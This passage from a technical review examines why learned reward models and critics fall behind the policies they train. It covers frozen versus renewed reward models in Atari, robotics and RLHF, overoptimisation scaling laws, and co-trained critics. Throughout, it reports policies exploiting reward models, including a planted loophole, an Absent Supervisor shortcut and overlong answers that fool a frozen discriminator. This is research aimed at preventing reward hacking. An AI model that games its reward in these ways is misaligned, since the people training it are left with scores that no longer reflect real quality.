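McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, demonstrated errors in rarely visited states using a small grid of two rooms, where the agent earned reward by staying in the inner one. The first agent rarely went into the outer room, so few labels came from there, and the predictor arbitrarily gave some of its squares a high reward. Some new agents trained on the frozen predictor did better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with true reward near zero. Averaging five separately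 trained predictors removed these failures because the predictors' random errors partly cancelled, but it made almost no difference to the first agent. Christiano and colleagues had averaged three predictors in most of their runs, whereas Ibarz and colleagues used only one, so averaging might have prevented some of the failures in the latter's frozen test.

### Too few labels, wrong labels or a poor fit

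A shortage of labels does not explain the difference between frozen and online training in either study. In the 2017 test, both versions had about the same number of labels. In the 2018 test, the frozen predictor had all 6,800 from the start, while the online predictor did not have that many until the very end.

McKinney and colleagues collected 2,000 simulated comparisons in every run on the two-legged HalfCheetah and varied only how long the first agent trained, from 1 to 8 million steps in total. Longer training improved the first agent, but new agents trained on the frozen predictor did worse. With the longest training, the comparisons came mostly from fast running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the predictor then had too little information to guide an untrained agent. The effect may depend on the task, since it did not appear in a simple grid world.

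Label noise is also an unlikely cause. The 2017 test used error-free simulated labels. The 2018 frozen test almost certainly did too, because Ibarz and colleagues picked the best of several runs for it, and only one of their runs had human labels. Their human labellers did make mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, though, and simulated mistakes at that rate did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. With noisy labels, even online training sometimes went through temporary periods when the predicted reward rose while the true score fell.

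A poor fit to the labels also doesn't explain which games failed. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predictor's training loss was close to the lowest value possible, yet the new agents failed. Enduro, a racing game, had the worst fit by far, with a loss more than four times the minimum, but freezing did no serious harm there. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that predictors can also be accurate on new comparisons and still reward bad behaviour. Its predictors even scored the resulting agents higher than agents trained on the true reward. This is a case of misfit, and it shows that high accuracy on held-out labels doesn't prove a predictor is safe to freeze.

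Marklund and colleagues explain the ladder differently. People often choose a clip because it seems likely to lead to success later, and the standard method treats that likelihood as reward. An agent can then repeatedly collect the reward for getting close to a goal without reaching it. They prove that in a three-state example this produces the worst possible policy even with unlimited comparisons covering every state, so more labels of the same kind would not help.

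Anticipation by the labeller explains the human-labelled runs better than it explains the frozen test. A program that counts only the points within a clip does not anticipate anything, although the ambiguity about timing can have a similar effect. If anticipation were the main cause, online training should also have failed, and with human labels it sometimes did. Ibarz and colleagues report that their labellers tried to encourage promising behaviour and instead created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repeated, unproductive behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Continued updates keep a predictor close to the labeller's judgement, so they cannot correct a fault in that judgement.

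The 2018 design stopped the predictor's learning and also replaced the old agent with a new one, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. Two further runs would have separated them, one that continued training the first agent on the frozen predictor and one that trained a new agent while the finished predictor kept receiving labels. The 2017 test does not have this problem, but its predictor had seen only early play. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the predictor needs labels on the behavior of the agent it is training, but they don't measure how quickly it needs them.

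### Freezing and updating in recent control tasks

Freezing can also protect a predictor if the later data are worse than the earlier data. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) used seven tasks with a planted loophole, four of which they built themselves. In one, a robot arm earned a large bonus by holding its tip in a small region unrelated to its task. Their reward model learned from the rewards the agent observed, not from preferences, and its early data contained no examples of the loophole being used. They then froze the model and trained the agent on its predictions.

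In five of the seven tasks, the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. These included all three robotics tasks, where the reward model had learned only from random movement, much as the early-label predictors of 2017 had learned from early play. The result was probably better than in 2017 because the reward was easier to learn. The model received a number at every step instead of a choice between clips, and the rewards were simple functions of quantities such as speed and effort. Opryshko and colleagues argue that a model that kept learning from all the new data would have learned to predict the planted bonus, although they did not run that comparison.

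In a grid world called Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut is forbidden whether or not a supervisor is watching, nine of ten agents trained on the frozen model scored below the worst agent trained on the true reward. In one of the ten runs with a four-legged robot, the agent exploited the frozen model's errors. Its predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

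The paper's own method lets the reward model keep learning but screens the new data. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the algorithm trains one copy of the agent with that experience and one without it, then scores both using the current reward and value models. It discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. In the Absent Supervisor environment, this method performed as well as training on the true reward. This result doesn't isolate the effect of updating the reward model rather than freezing it, because the screened agent also learned from observed rewards instead of predicted ones.

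Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead choose which behaviour to label based on what the current policy does. Their method starts with a hand-written reward function. Each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, asks for preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and learns a correction to the reward. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the original overrated. Unlike the 2017 Atari predictor, the correction is trained on preferences from every earlier round, so old exploits stay in the data. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and needed substantially fewer preferences to train good policies.

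## Language models trained on human preferences: renewing the reward model

Chatbot developers use much the same method as the Atari experiments, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually keep the reward model frozen while the policy trains. Afterwards, they can collect labels on the new policy's answers, fit a new reward model and train the policy again, a procedure called iterated RLHF.

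### The reward-model loss and the KL penalty

The reward model $R$ learns from the same preference formula as the Atari predictor, with whole answers in place of clips. For a prompt $s$, let $a_w$ be the answer that a person preferred and $a_l$ the one they rejected. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(s,a_w) - R(s,a_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the loss.

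The reward model's loss is an average over the answers that people labelled. These usually come from the starting policy, a language model trained to imitate example answers. If the starting policy would almost never write some answer, a wrong score for that answer has almost no effect on the loss.

The policy $\pi$ then trains to maximise

$$R(s,a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a \mid s)}.$$

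The KL divergence from the starting policy, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its starting probability, averaged over the policy's answers. At 10 nats, a typical answer has become about 22,000 times as probable as it was at the start. The penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate.

In practice the KL penalty can be very weak. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set its coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001, and the KL typically stayed below 100 nats. The penalty was therefore typically less than 0.1 points, which would shift a predicted preference from 50% to only 52.5%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

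### Measuring true reward with a gold model

Finding out when a policy starts to exploit its reward model requires measuring true reward many times during training, which would take many human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on those labels. The policy was then trained on a small model's score, while the gold model's score served as the true reward.

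The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL, the gold score during reinforcement learning followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are fitted constants. The formula puts the peak at $\log d = \alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1$. By about 7.4 times the KL at the peak, the policy has lost everything it gained. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta_{\text{RL}}$, so their peaks were later and higher.

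Varying the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping training early would. The penalty therefore limited the damage from an inaccurate reward model but didn't help the policy gain a higher gold score from it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

More training on the same labels did not help either. Four passes through a set of labels gave the same gold score as one pass, whereas one pass through four times as many labels gave a substantially higher score.

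Gao and colleagues also estimated what renewal could achieve. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and every stage follows the same formula. The total gold score is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d) + \beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k.$$

At the distance where true reward peaks with a single reward model, two stages would give 69% more true reward and four would give 139% more. Renewal does not change $\alpha$, which reflects the random errors that a reward model makes even on familiar answers (called misfit in other critics). It helps only with the errors that grow as the policy moves away from the labelled answers (called lag).

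### Early practice: labels from the latest policy

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that their reward models became less reliable at higher scores and attributed this to a lack of data on very good answers. To fix this, they trained the best policy they could, had people compare its answers, added those comparisons to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and policy. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so they had people label answers from several versions of the policy at once.

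A further experiment compared two 52-billion-parameter policies to test whether it mattered which answers people labelled. The first policy's reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the original data. The second's was trained on the same number, split equally among the original data, answers that an earlier reward model had ranked best of several, and answers from policies trained by RLHF. People clearly preferred the second policy. The amount of data and the training settings were the same, so the improvement came from the choice of answers to label.

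New labels can't fix every problem at high scores. Some of the project's earlier policies recommended therapy or professional help in response to almost any sensitive question. Their harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the labelled data, where the reward model had seen few examples. But the labellers had been choosing the *more harmful* of two answers, to explore the model's weaknesses, so more of these labels would have shown the policy what to avoid, but not what an excellent answer to a difficult question looks like.

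Meta's Llama 2 team did something similar in 2023. Before each new round of tuning, they collected preferences on the latest model's answers, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those in its training data. Both teams collected new labels about once a week.

### Four rounds of renewal

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured true reward over four rounds of renewing the reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new reward model trained on the labels. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with PPO, the algorithm described earlier for reasoning models. Almost every setup had eight random seeds, and one had four.

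The KL penalty was so weak that a divergence of 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02 points. In an answer of 256 tokens, the longest allowed, that divergence means each token has become about 2.2 times as probable on average. In the first round, the true reward turned negative beyond roughly 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL, however Wolf and colleagues combined the labels, provided the policy restarted from its original version each round. The gap between the learned and true rewards narrowed with each round, but the gains became small after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setup.

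Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest labels, or a constant-size sample from all rounds, worked less well. When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging those from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. When they had 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling.

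The most reliable starting policy for each round was the original one. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, that policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with new reward models. According to Wolf and colleagues, this happened because long training had made the policy's answers less varied. A policy that produces few kinds of answer gives the labeller little to compare and has few good answers for training to reinforce.

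As a compromise, they also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final parameters. Results improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

Gao and colleagues assume in their calculation that the policy continues from one stage to the next, which is the design that failed here. The two results are compatible because they divide a fixed distance into shorter stages, whereas each round in this experiment went past the peak. A policy that stopped before the peak might continue safely with a new reward model.

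### Why old labels still help

A preference label stays correct however much the policy changes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes online RLHF as a loop that adds newly labelled answers in each round and refits the reward model to all the labels so far.

The experiments by Wolf and colleagues separate the benefit of newer labels from the benefit of more labels. A reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 labels, the same number as in the first round, prevented the collapse at high KL, so that improvement came from labelling a later policy's answers. Pooling gave 4,000 labels by the fourth round. A constant-size sample from all four rounds did only slightly better than the newest labels alone, so most of pooling's additional benefit probably came from the number of labels rather than from covering more kinds of answer.

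Old labels may still help when the policy restarts each round, because its first answers resemble the oldest labelled ones. A reward model trained only on the latest policy's answers would have to extrapolate to those early answers. Old labels also keep examples of past exploits in the training data, much as a buffer of old images does for a discriminator.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

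Average scores can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers, which influence the policy most. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores. They scaled both sets of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 and computed the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If $r$ and $r'$ are scores from the learned model, $g$ and $g'$ are scores from the gold model, and $k$ is a similarity function that is highest when two scores are equal, then

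$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,g)].$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero when the two distributions are identical. With pooled labels, the MMD fell at first as the policy's answers became more like those in the reward model's training data, then rose again at high KL. This happened in every round and most sharply in the first, as expected if the reward model became inaccurate when the policy moved beyond that data.

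The MMD can miss serious errors because it compares the overall distributions of the two models' scores, not their scores for each answer. Suppose the gold scores follow a bell curve centered on zero and the learned model gives every answer the negative of its gold score. The two distributions are identical, so the MMD is zero, but the learned model ranks every pair of answers in the wrong order.

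Wolf and colleagues also ask whether repeated renewal must eventually settle. A reward model is *performatively stable* if training a policy against it, labelling that policy's answers and refitting gives the same reward model again. Such a reward model no longer lags behind the policy. An existing theorem guarantees convergence to a stable reward model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO generally breaks the last condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy.

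### Reweighting old labels instead of buying new ones

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to adapt the reward model to the current policy without new labels. They argue that because a reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, its best fit depends on which answers matter most, even with unlimited data.

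Suppose a reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points for each extra word, but quality improves up to 100 words and declines after that. If most labelled answers are shorter than 100 words, the best fit rewards length. Once the policy writes 150-word answers, the best fit for those answers would penalise length. The old data may contain enough long answers to show the decline, but they have too little influence on the fit.

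Importance weighting gives them more. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that wrote the labelled answers and $\pi_i$ the current one. The loss on the current policy's answers equals a weighted loss on the old ones, with the weight

$$w = \frac{P(s)\,\pi_i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l \mid s)\,P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s)}{P(s)\,\pi_1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l \mid s)\,P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l \mid s)}.$$

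The prompt's probability $P(s)$ and the human preference probability cancel because neither depends on the policy. If one answer has become three times as probable and the other has become half as probable, the pair gets a weight of $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. Both policies are language models that can compute these probabilities, so no one has to write or label another answer.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this weighted loss leads to the best reward model for the current policy. But the error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, which can be enormous for long answers. They first tested the method on a problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. With exact weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled.

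In the language model experiments, the reward model was retrained after every 100,000 training samples. The KL penalty was also measured from the latest policy instead of the original one, and the value model and optimiser were reset. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers. The Pythia 1B summarisation results are averages over three seeds, and the others come from single runs.

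| Policy and task | Starting policy | Standard RLHF | Reweighted, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method beat standard RLHF in all six cases. It also did better when the language model GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model, winning 70.4% of comparisons, compared with 57.0% for standard RLHF. Retraining the reward model added about a fifth to the training time.

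### How much the weights contribute

The reweighting may have contributed little to the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues tested parts of their method separately on Pythia 1B summaries, with one seed for each version.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets of the value model and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new KL reference each round | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
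| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference accounted for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, even though the reward model stayed frozen. True reward rose as the policy moved further from the reward model's training data. It should have fallen if the reward model had already become seriously misleading, so the original KL penalty was probably too restrictive. Weakening the penalty in standard PPO also helped, though less than the full method.

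The remaining 4.2 points came with the retrained reward models, but the weights on their training pairs were almost uniform, so the reweighted data was very close to the original data. Exact weights would have been unusable because a few pairs would dominate the training. A pair whose probability ratio has a logarithm of 100, for example, has an exact weight of about $10^{43}$. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns $10^{43}$ into 1.1. They also divided by a mixture of the old and new probabilities, which capped every weight at 1.002. A pair with a log-ratio of −100 still had a weight of 0.90.

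They suggest that raising the ratio for a whole answer to the power of 0.001 roughly gives its average per token. But a pair of their 106-token chat answers has 212 tokens, so a per-token average would need a power of about 0.005.

Stronger weights did not consistently help or hurt. Without the cap, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, each from one run. If the weights were the main cause, a thirtyfold change in the power would probably have had a clearer effect. Ackermann and colleagues don't report a run with exactly equal weights, which would have been the most direct test.

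Retraining the reward model can help even with equal weights. A round of training pushes the policy toward answers that the first reward model happens to overrate. A second model trained on the same labels would probably make somewhat different random errors, so it would overrate fewer of those answers. Chance may also explain part of the 4.2 points, since the full method's results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points.

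### Why less frequent renewal did better

In further Pythia 1B experiments, Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining the reward model more often helped only near the beginning of training. Retraining after every 100,000 samples gave a higher final reward than retraining after every 50,000 or 25,000, and retraining after every 10,000 was significantly worse. This suggests that lag was not the main problem, since more frequent retraining should then have helped.

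A new reward model changes what PPO's value model has to predict. Even if the old and new reward models rank all answers identically, the new one may score every answer 3 points higher, because the training loss depends only on differences between answers' scores. A value model fitted to the old scores would then be 3 points too low everywhere, and PPO would treat almost every answer as better than expected.

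Ackermann and colleagues reset the value model each time they renewed the reward model, so it had to learn the new scores from scratch. Its error was high for roughly the first 20,000 samples. With renewal every 100,000 samples, the policy trained with a poor value model for about a fifth of each round. With renewal every 10,000, the value model was reset before its error could fall. More frequent renewal therefore reduced the reward model's lag but increased the value model's error.

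The experiment doesn't prove that the value model was the cause, because renewing the reward model more often also moved the KL reference more often, which let the policy move further from its starting point. GRPO has no value model, so repeating the test with it would help separate the two effects. In a different approach, *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the reward model on the current policy's answers at every step and simultaneously adjusts the value predictions to the new average reward.

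### Updating the reward model during training

Larger experiments in 2026 updated the reward model while the policy was still training. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma policy with 9 billion parameters. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. They compared four schedules:

- **Offline:** collect all the labels from the original policy, then train the reward model and the policy once.
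- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 labels, train a new reward model on all labels so far and a new policy from the original one.
- **Online:** update both models after every 64 labels.
- **Online with exploration:** also choose which answers to label, by finding the pair on which 100 small reward predictors disagree most.

All three alternatives did much better than offline training. With exploration, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the result of 200,000 offline labels. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold advantage at a million labels, but that projection extrapolates a fitted curve well beyond the 200,000 prompts they had for training.

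The Google DeepMind researchers also state that periodically renewing the reward model helps more as the interval gets shorter, the opposite of what Ackermann and colleagues found. Differences between the two methods could explain this. At Google DeepMind, each renewal used new labels on the latest policy's answers, and the policy update used no value model that had to relearn.

Keeping the reward model up to date did not by itself make online training stable. With earlier online algorithms, performance collapsed after some number of batches, and lowering the learning rate only delayed the collapse and reduced performance. Asghari and colleagues prevented it with a small change to the policy's update, which normally raises the probability of the better answer in a pair and lowers that of the other with equal force. They added a small positive number to the training signal for each answer,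 making the upward push slightly stronger than the downward one. They did not change the reward model's update rule, which suggests that the collapse came mainly from how the policy learned and not from a lagging critic.

Other methods update the reward model without buying new labels. R2M, introduced in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing an answer. After each policy step, R2M takes the answers with the highest and lowest current scores for each prompt, treats them as a preference pair, and updates a small part of the reward model.

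R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter policy trained by GRPO from 29.5% to 35.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. Updating only the reward model's final layer, without the hidden states, gave 32.0%. Adding the hidden states without any updates reduced the win rate to 25.6%, so the full gain required both parts.

R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set of preference pairs from 72.3% to 78.6% in the 8-billion-parameter experiments. This gain is useful but does not measure lag, because the test answers did not come from the current policy. The method has no direct way to correct a confident mistake. If the reward model strongly overrates a certain style, answers in that style get the highest scores, become the preferred examples and reinforce the error.

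*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a policy that writes critiques of answers, and a second model that scores the critiques. Each iteration first updates the scoring model on one part of the data, so that its scores fit the policy's current critiques, and then uses it to score critiques on the rest.

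## Language-model critics trained together with the policy

A reward model only scores an answer, whereas a critic that is a full language model can also explain what is wrong with it. Since 2025, several systems have trained language-model critics of both kinds in the same run as the policy, so that the critic keeps up. Outside evidence is then important for keeping the critic accurate, because a critic that learns only from the policy's latest outputs may come to agree with them.

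### How ECHO uses written advice

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, introduced ECHO, a method for training agents, which are language models that act over many steps. Each round has four stages:

1. The policy attempts a task, and the task's official scoring gives the attempt a score $s_o$ between 0 and 1.
2. The critic, which starts from the same pretrained model as the policy, reads the attempt and its score and writes eight separate critiques. Each contains one or two pieces of general advice.
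3. The policy tries again eight times, once with each critique, and each new attempt gets a score $s_r$.
4. GRPO, the group-based algorithm described earlier, updates both models. The policy's reward is the new score, and the critic's reward depends on how much its critique improved the score.

The policy's reward comes from the official scoring, such as whether the agent bought a product that matched the request, and never from the critic. Bad advice from the critic can waste an attempt, but it can't give a bad result a high score, as a faulty reward model can. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the official scoring is biased, both the critic and the policy will learn to exploit it.

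The critic's reward is

$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + \eta}{1 - s_r + \eta}, \qquad \eta = 0.1.$$

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns a reward of 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. The larger reward is meant to keep the critic finding small flaws in attempts that are already good.

In practice, the formula changes only the relative spacing of rewards among the eight critiques of one first attempt. GRPO subtracts their average reward, which cancels $s_o$, and divides by the standard deviation, which puts every such group on the same scale. If three new attempts score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the gap between the best two is 20% of the total range with a plain difference in scores and 39% with the logarithm. This spacing still seems to matter, because with a plain difference as the reward, final scores fell by 2 to 4 points on the two tasks that award partial credit.

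### Whether a fixed critic's advice goes stale

Li and colleagues tested whether the agent's mistakes change during training. They collected failed attempts at the same test tasks from early, middle and late versions of a policy. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, described the cause of each failure, and the researchers plotted the descriptions so that similar ones lay close together. The clusters moved substantially between stages for online shopping (WebShop) and question answering with a search tool (DeepSearch). They overlapped more for household tasks (ALFWorld) and simulated science experiments (SciWorld), but still shifted.

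They then repeated the training with the critic frozen. The table gives final scores out of 100.

| Policy | Critic | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (GRPO) | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| | Frozen | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
| | Co-trained (ECHO) | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (GRPO) | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 | 74.1 |
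| | Frozen | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 | 73.0 |
| | Co-trained (ECHO) | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 | 79.0 |

The co-trained critic did better in all eight comparisons. A frozen critic was slightly worse on average than no critic, entirely because of SciWorld, where it lowered the policy's score by 9 to 11 points. Li and colleagues suspect that the policy followed irrelevant advice there.

These results don't show how much of the harm came from lag. The frozen critic was apparently the pretrained model, which had not been trained to give advice on these tasks, so ECHO's lead combines the benefits of learning to give advice and of keeping that advice current as the policy changes. The WebShop training curves are some evidence of lag, since the policy with the frozen critic did well at first and then slowed. Freezing a critic halfway through training, after it had learned the task, would separate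 the two effects better.

Another experiment measured how much the co-trained critic's advice helped. At three stages of training, the policy made eight new attempts with critiques and eight without. The critiques added 5.7, 4.8 and then 7.3 points on WebShop, and 2.5, 3.2 and 3.4 on SciWorld. The advice remained useful throughout, but the paper does not give the same figures for a frozen critic. The policy also got better at following advice. New attempts fixed the problem identified in the critique about 75% of the time early in training and at least 90% later, as judged by Gemini.

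The advice also became more specific on WebShop, where general guidance fell from 62% of critiques to 9% and critiques that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. ECHO took 11% to 25% longer to train than GRPO alone, mostly because the second attempts had longer prompts.

### A teacher's answers as the anchor

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a small student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat using its answers, without access to its probabilities. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), is a GAN for text in which the student is the policy and the discriminator is the critic. For each prompt, the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's, using the preference loss used to train reward models. The student then trains with GRPO to raise the score the discriminator gives its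 answers.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show that the best-response score, like that of the classifier in *DMAD*, is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for an answer to the student's, up to a constant for each prompt. The correct score for an answer therefore falls as the student gives it more often, but a frozen discriminator keeps assigning the old score.

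Ye and colleagues compared GAD's co-trained discriminator with one fixed in advance. For the fixed one, they fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers, then froze it while they trained a discriminator on its output for two passes through the data. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. They saw no such exploitation with the co-trained discriminator through the end of training.

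This is better evidence of lag than ECHO's frozen critic, because the discriminator had just trained on this student and failed only after the student changed. Suppose the teacher's answers are slightly longer than the student's. A discriminator can learn to reward length, and if it is then frozen, it will keep rewarding length even after the student's answers become longer than the teacher's. A co-trained discriminator would train on the teacher's now shorter answers, labelled as better, and learn to favour shorter ones.

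GAD may not have entirely removed the tendency towards longer answers. On the main test set, the three Qwen students' answers started at an average of 322 to 345 tokens and ended at 414 to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. Ye and colleagues also selected the saved version of each student to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, which would hide some exploitation if it occurred.

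The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 50.8 with GAD, compared with 49.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and 51.7 for the teacher. GPT-4o assigned the scores, where 50 means equal to its own reference answer. Without the discriminator's usual preliminary training, the student scored only 49.0, so a critic that starts too far behind can eliminate GAD's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. A discriminator about twice the student's size did not help, which suggests that capacity was not the limit.

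The teacher's answers keep the discriminator from drifting, but it scores how closely an answer resembles the teacher's rather than how good the answer is. If the teacher often makes some mistake, the student earns reward for making it too.

### Checkable answers as the anchor

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) updates a reward model alongside a policy that solves maths problems. The reward model reads the problem, the policy's solution and a reference answer, and estimates whether the solution is correct. A simpler alternative is a rule-based checker, which extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. On a test set, 96% of the solutions this checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions because it could not parse unusual formats.

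Cooper uses the checker only where it is reliable. After the reward model scores a group of solutions, Cooper picks one that the checker accepts. A second language model rewrites this solution to end in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer is wrong. Cooper then trains the reward model to score the original above the rewritten version.

The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores. The paper's printed average for Qwen with the frozen reward model, 38.9%, does not match those scores.

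| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Co-trained reward model (Cooper) | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Training against the frozen reward model left both policies much worse than when they started. In the run that Hong and colleagues plot, accuracy collapsed around step 120 as the predicted reward jumped to nearly 1, the usual sign of overoptimisation, while Cooper's reward stayed around 0.5. But Cooper beat the rule-based checker by only half a point, so on problems with checkable answers, co-training mainly made the reward model safe to use.

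It is less clear how Cooper closes the loopholes. Its wrong examples are edited versions of correct solutions, not the policy's own exploits, so if the policy finds a kind of nonsense that scores well, no training pair labels it as wrong. The algorithm also skips the reward-model update for any problem where none of the solutions passes the checker, so the reward model gets fewer updates as the policy gets worse. Cooper may work because frequent updates stop the policy from drifting that far.

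Short runs may not need a co-trained critic. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) used a frozen critic as the only reward for a policy that proposes machine-learning ideas, with a majority vote over 16 critic outputs in its standard setting. The critic still gave a useful signal in runs of about 40 steps, well short of the 120 and 300 steps at which the frozen critics in the Cooper and GAD experiments failed.

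### Tasks without a checkable answer

Creative writing has no reference answer, so the critic has to be anchored to something else. In Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), the model judges its own answers on such tasks by comparing them in pairs against written criteria, called rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and others were written by the company's data team for particular kinds of request. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference datasets.

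During reinforcement learning, Moonshot AI keeps updating the critic on the current policy's answers to problems whose results a program can check. It expects this to make the critic's judgements of other answers more accurate too. This expectation is the scheme's weak point, because a critic that gets better at spotting wrong proofs does not necessarily get better at spotting dull stories, and the report's description of the method includes no measurements of whether it does. Only the human-written rubrics and the initial preference data directly constrain the critic on tasks that a program cannot check.

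Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested written critiques of creative writing and research reports. When they replaced the critic with a larger model and kept the same policy, a judge model rated the critiques higher, but the critiques did not reliably improve the policy's revisions. The same critiques improved a larger policy's revisions more. The best critique therefore depends on the policy that uses it, and can change as the policy learns.

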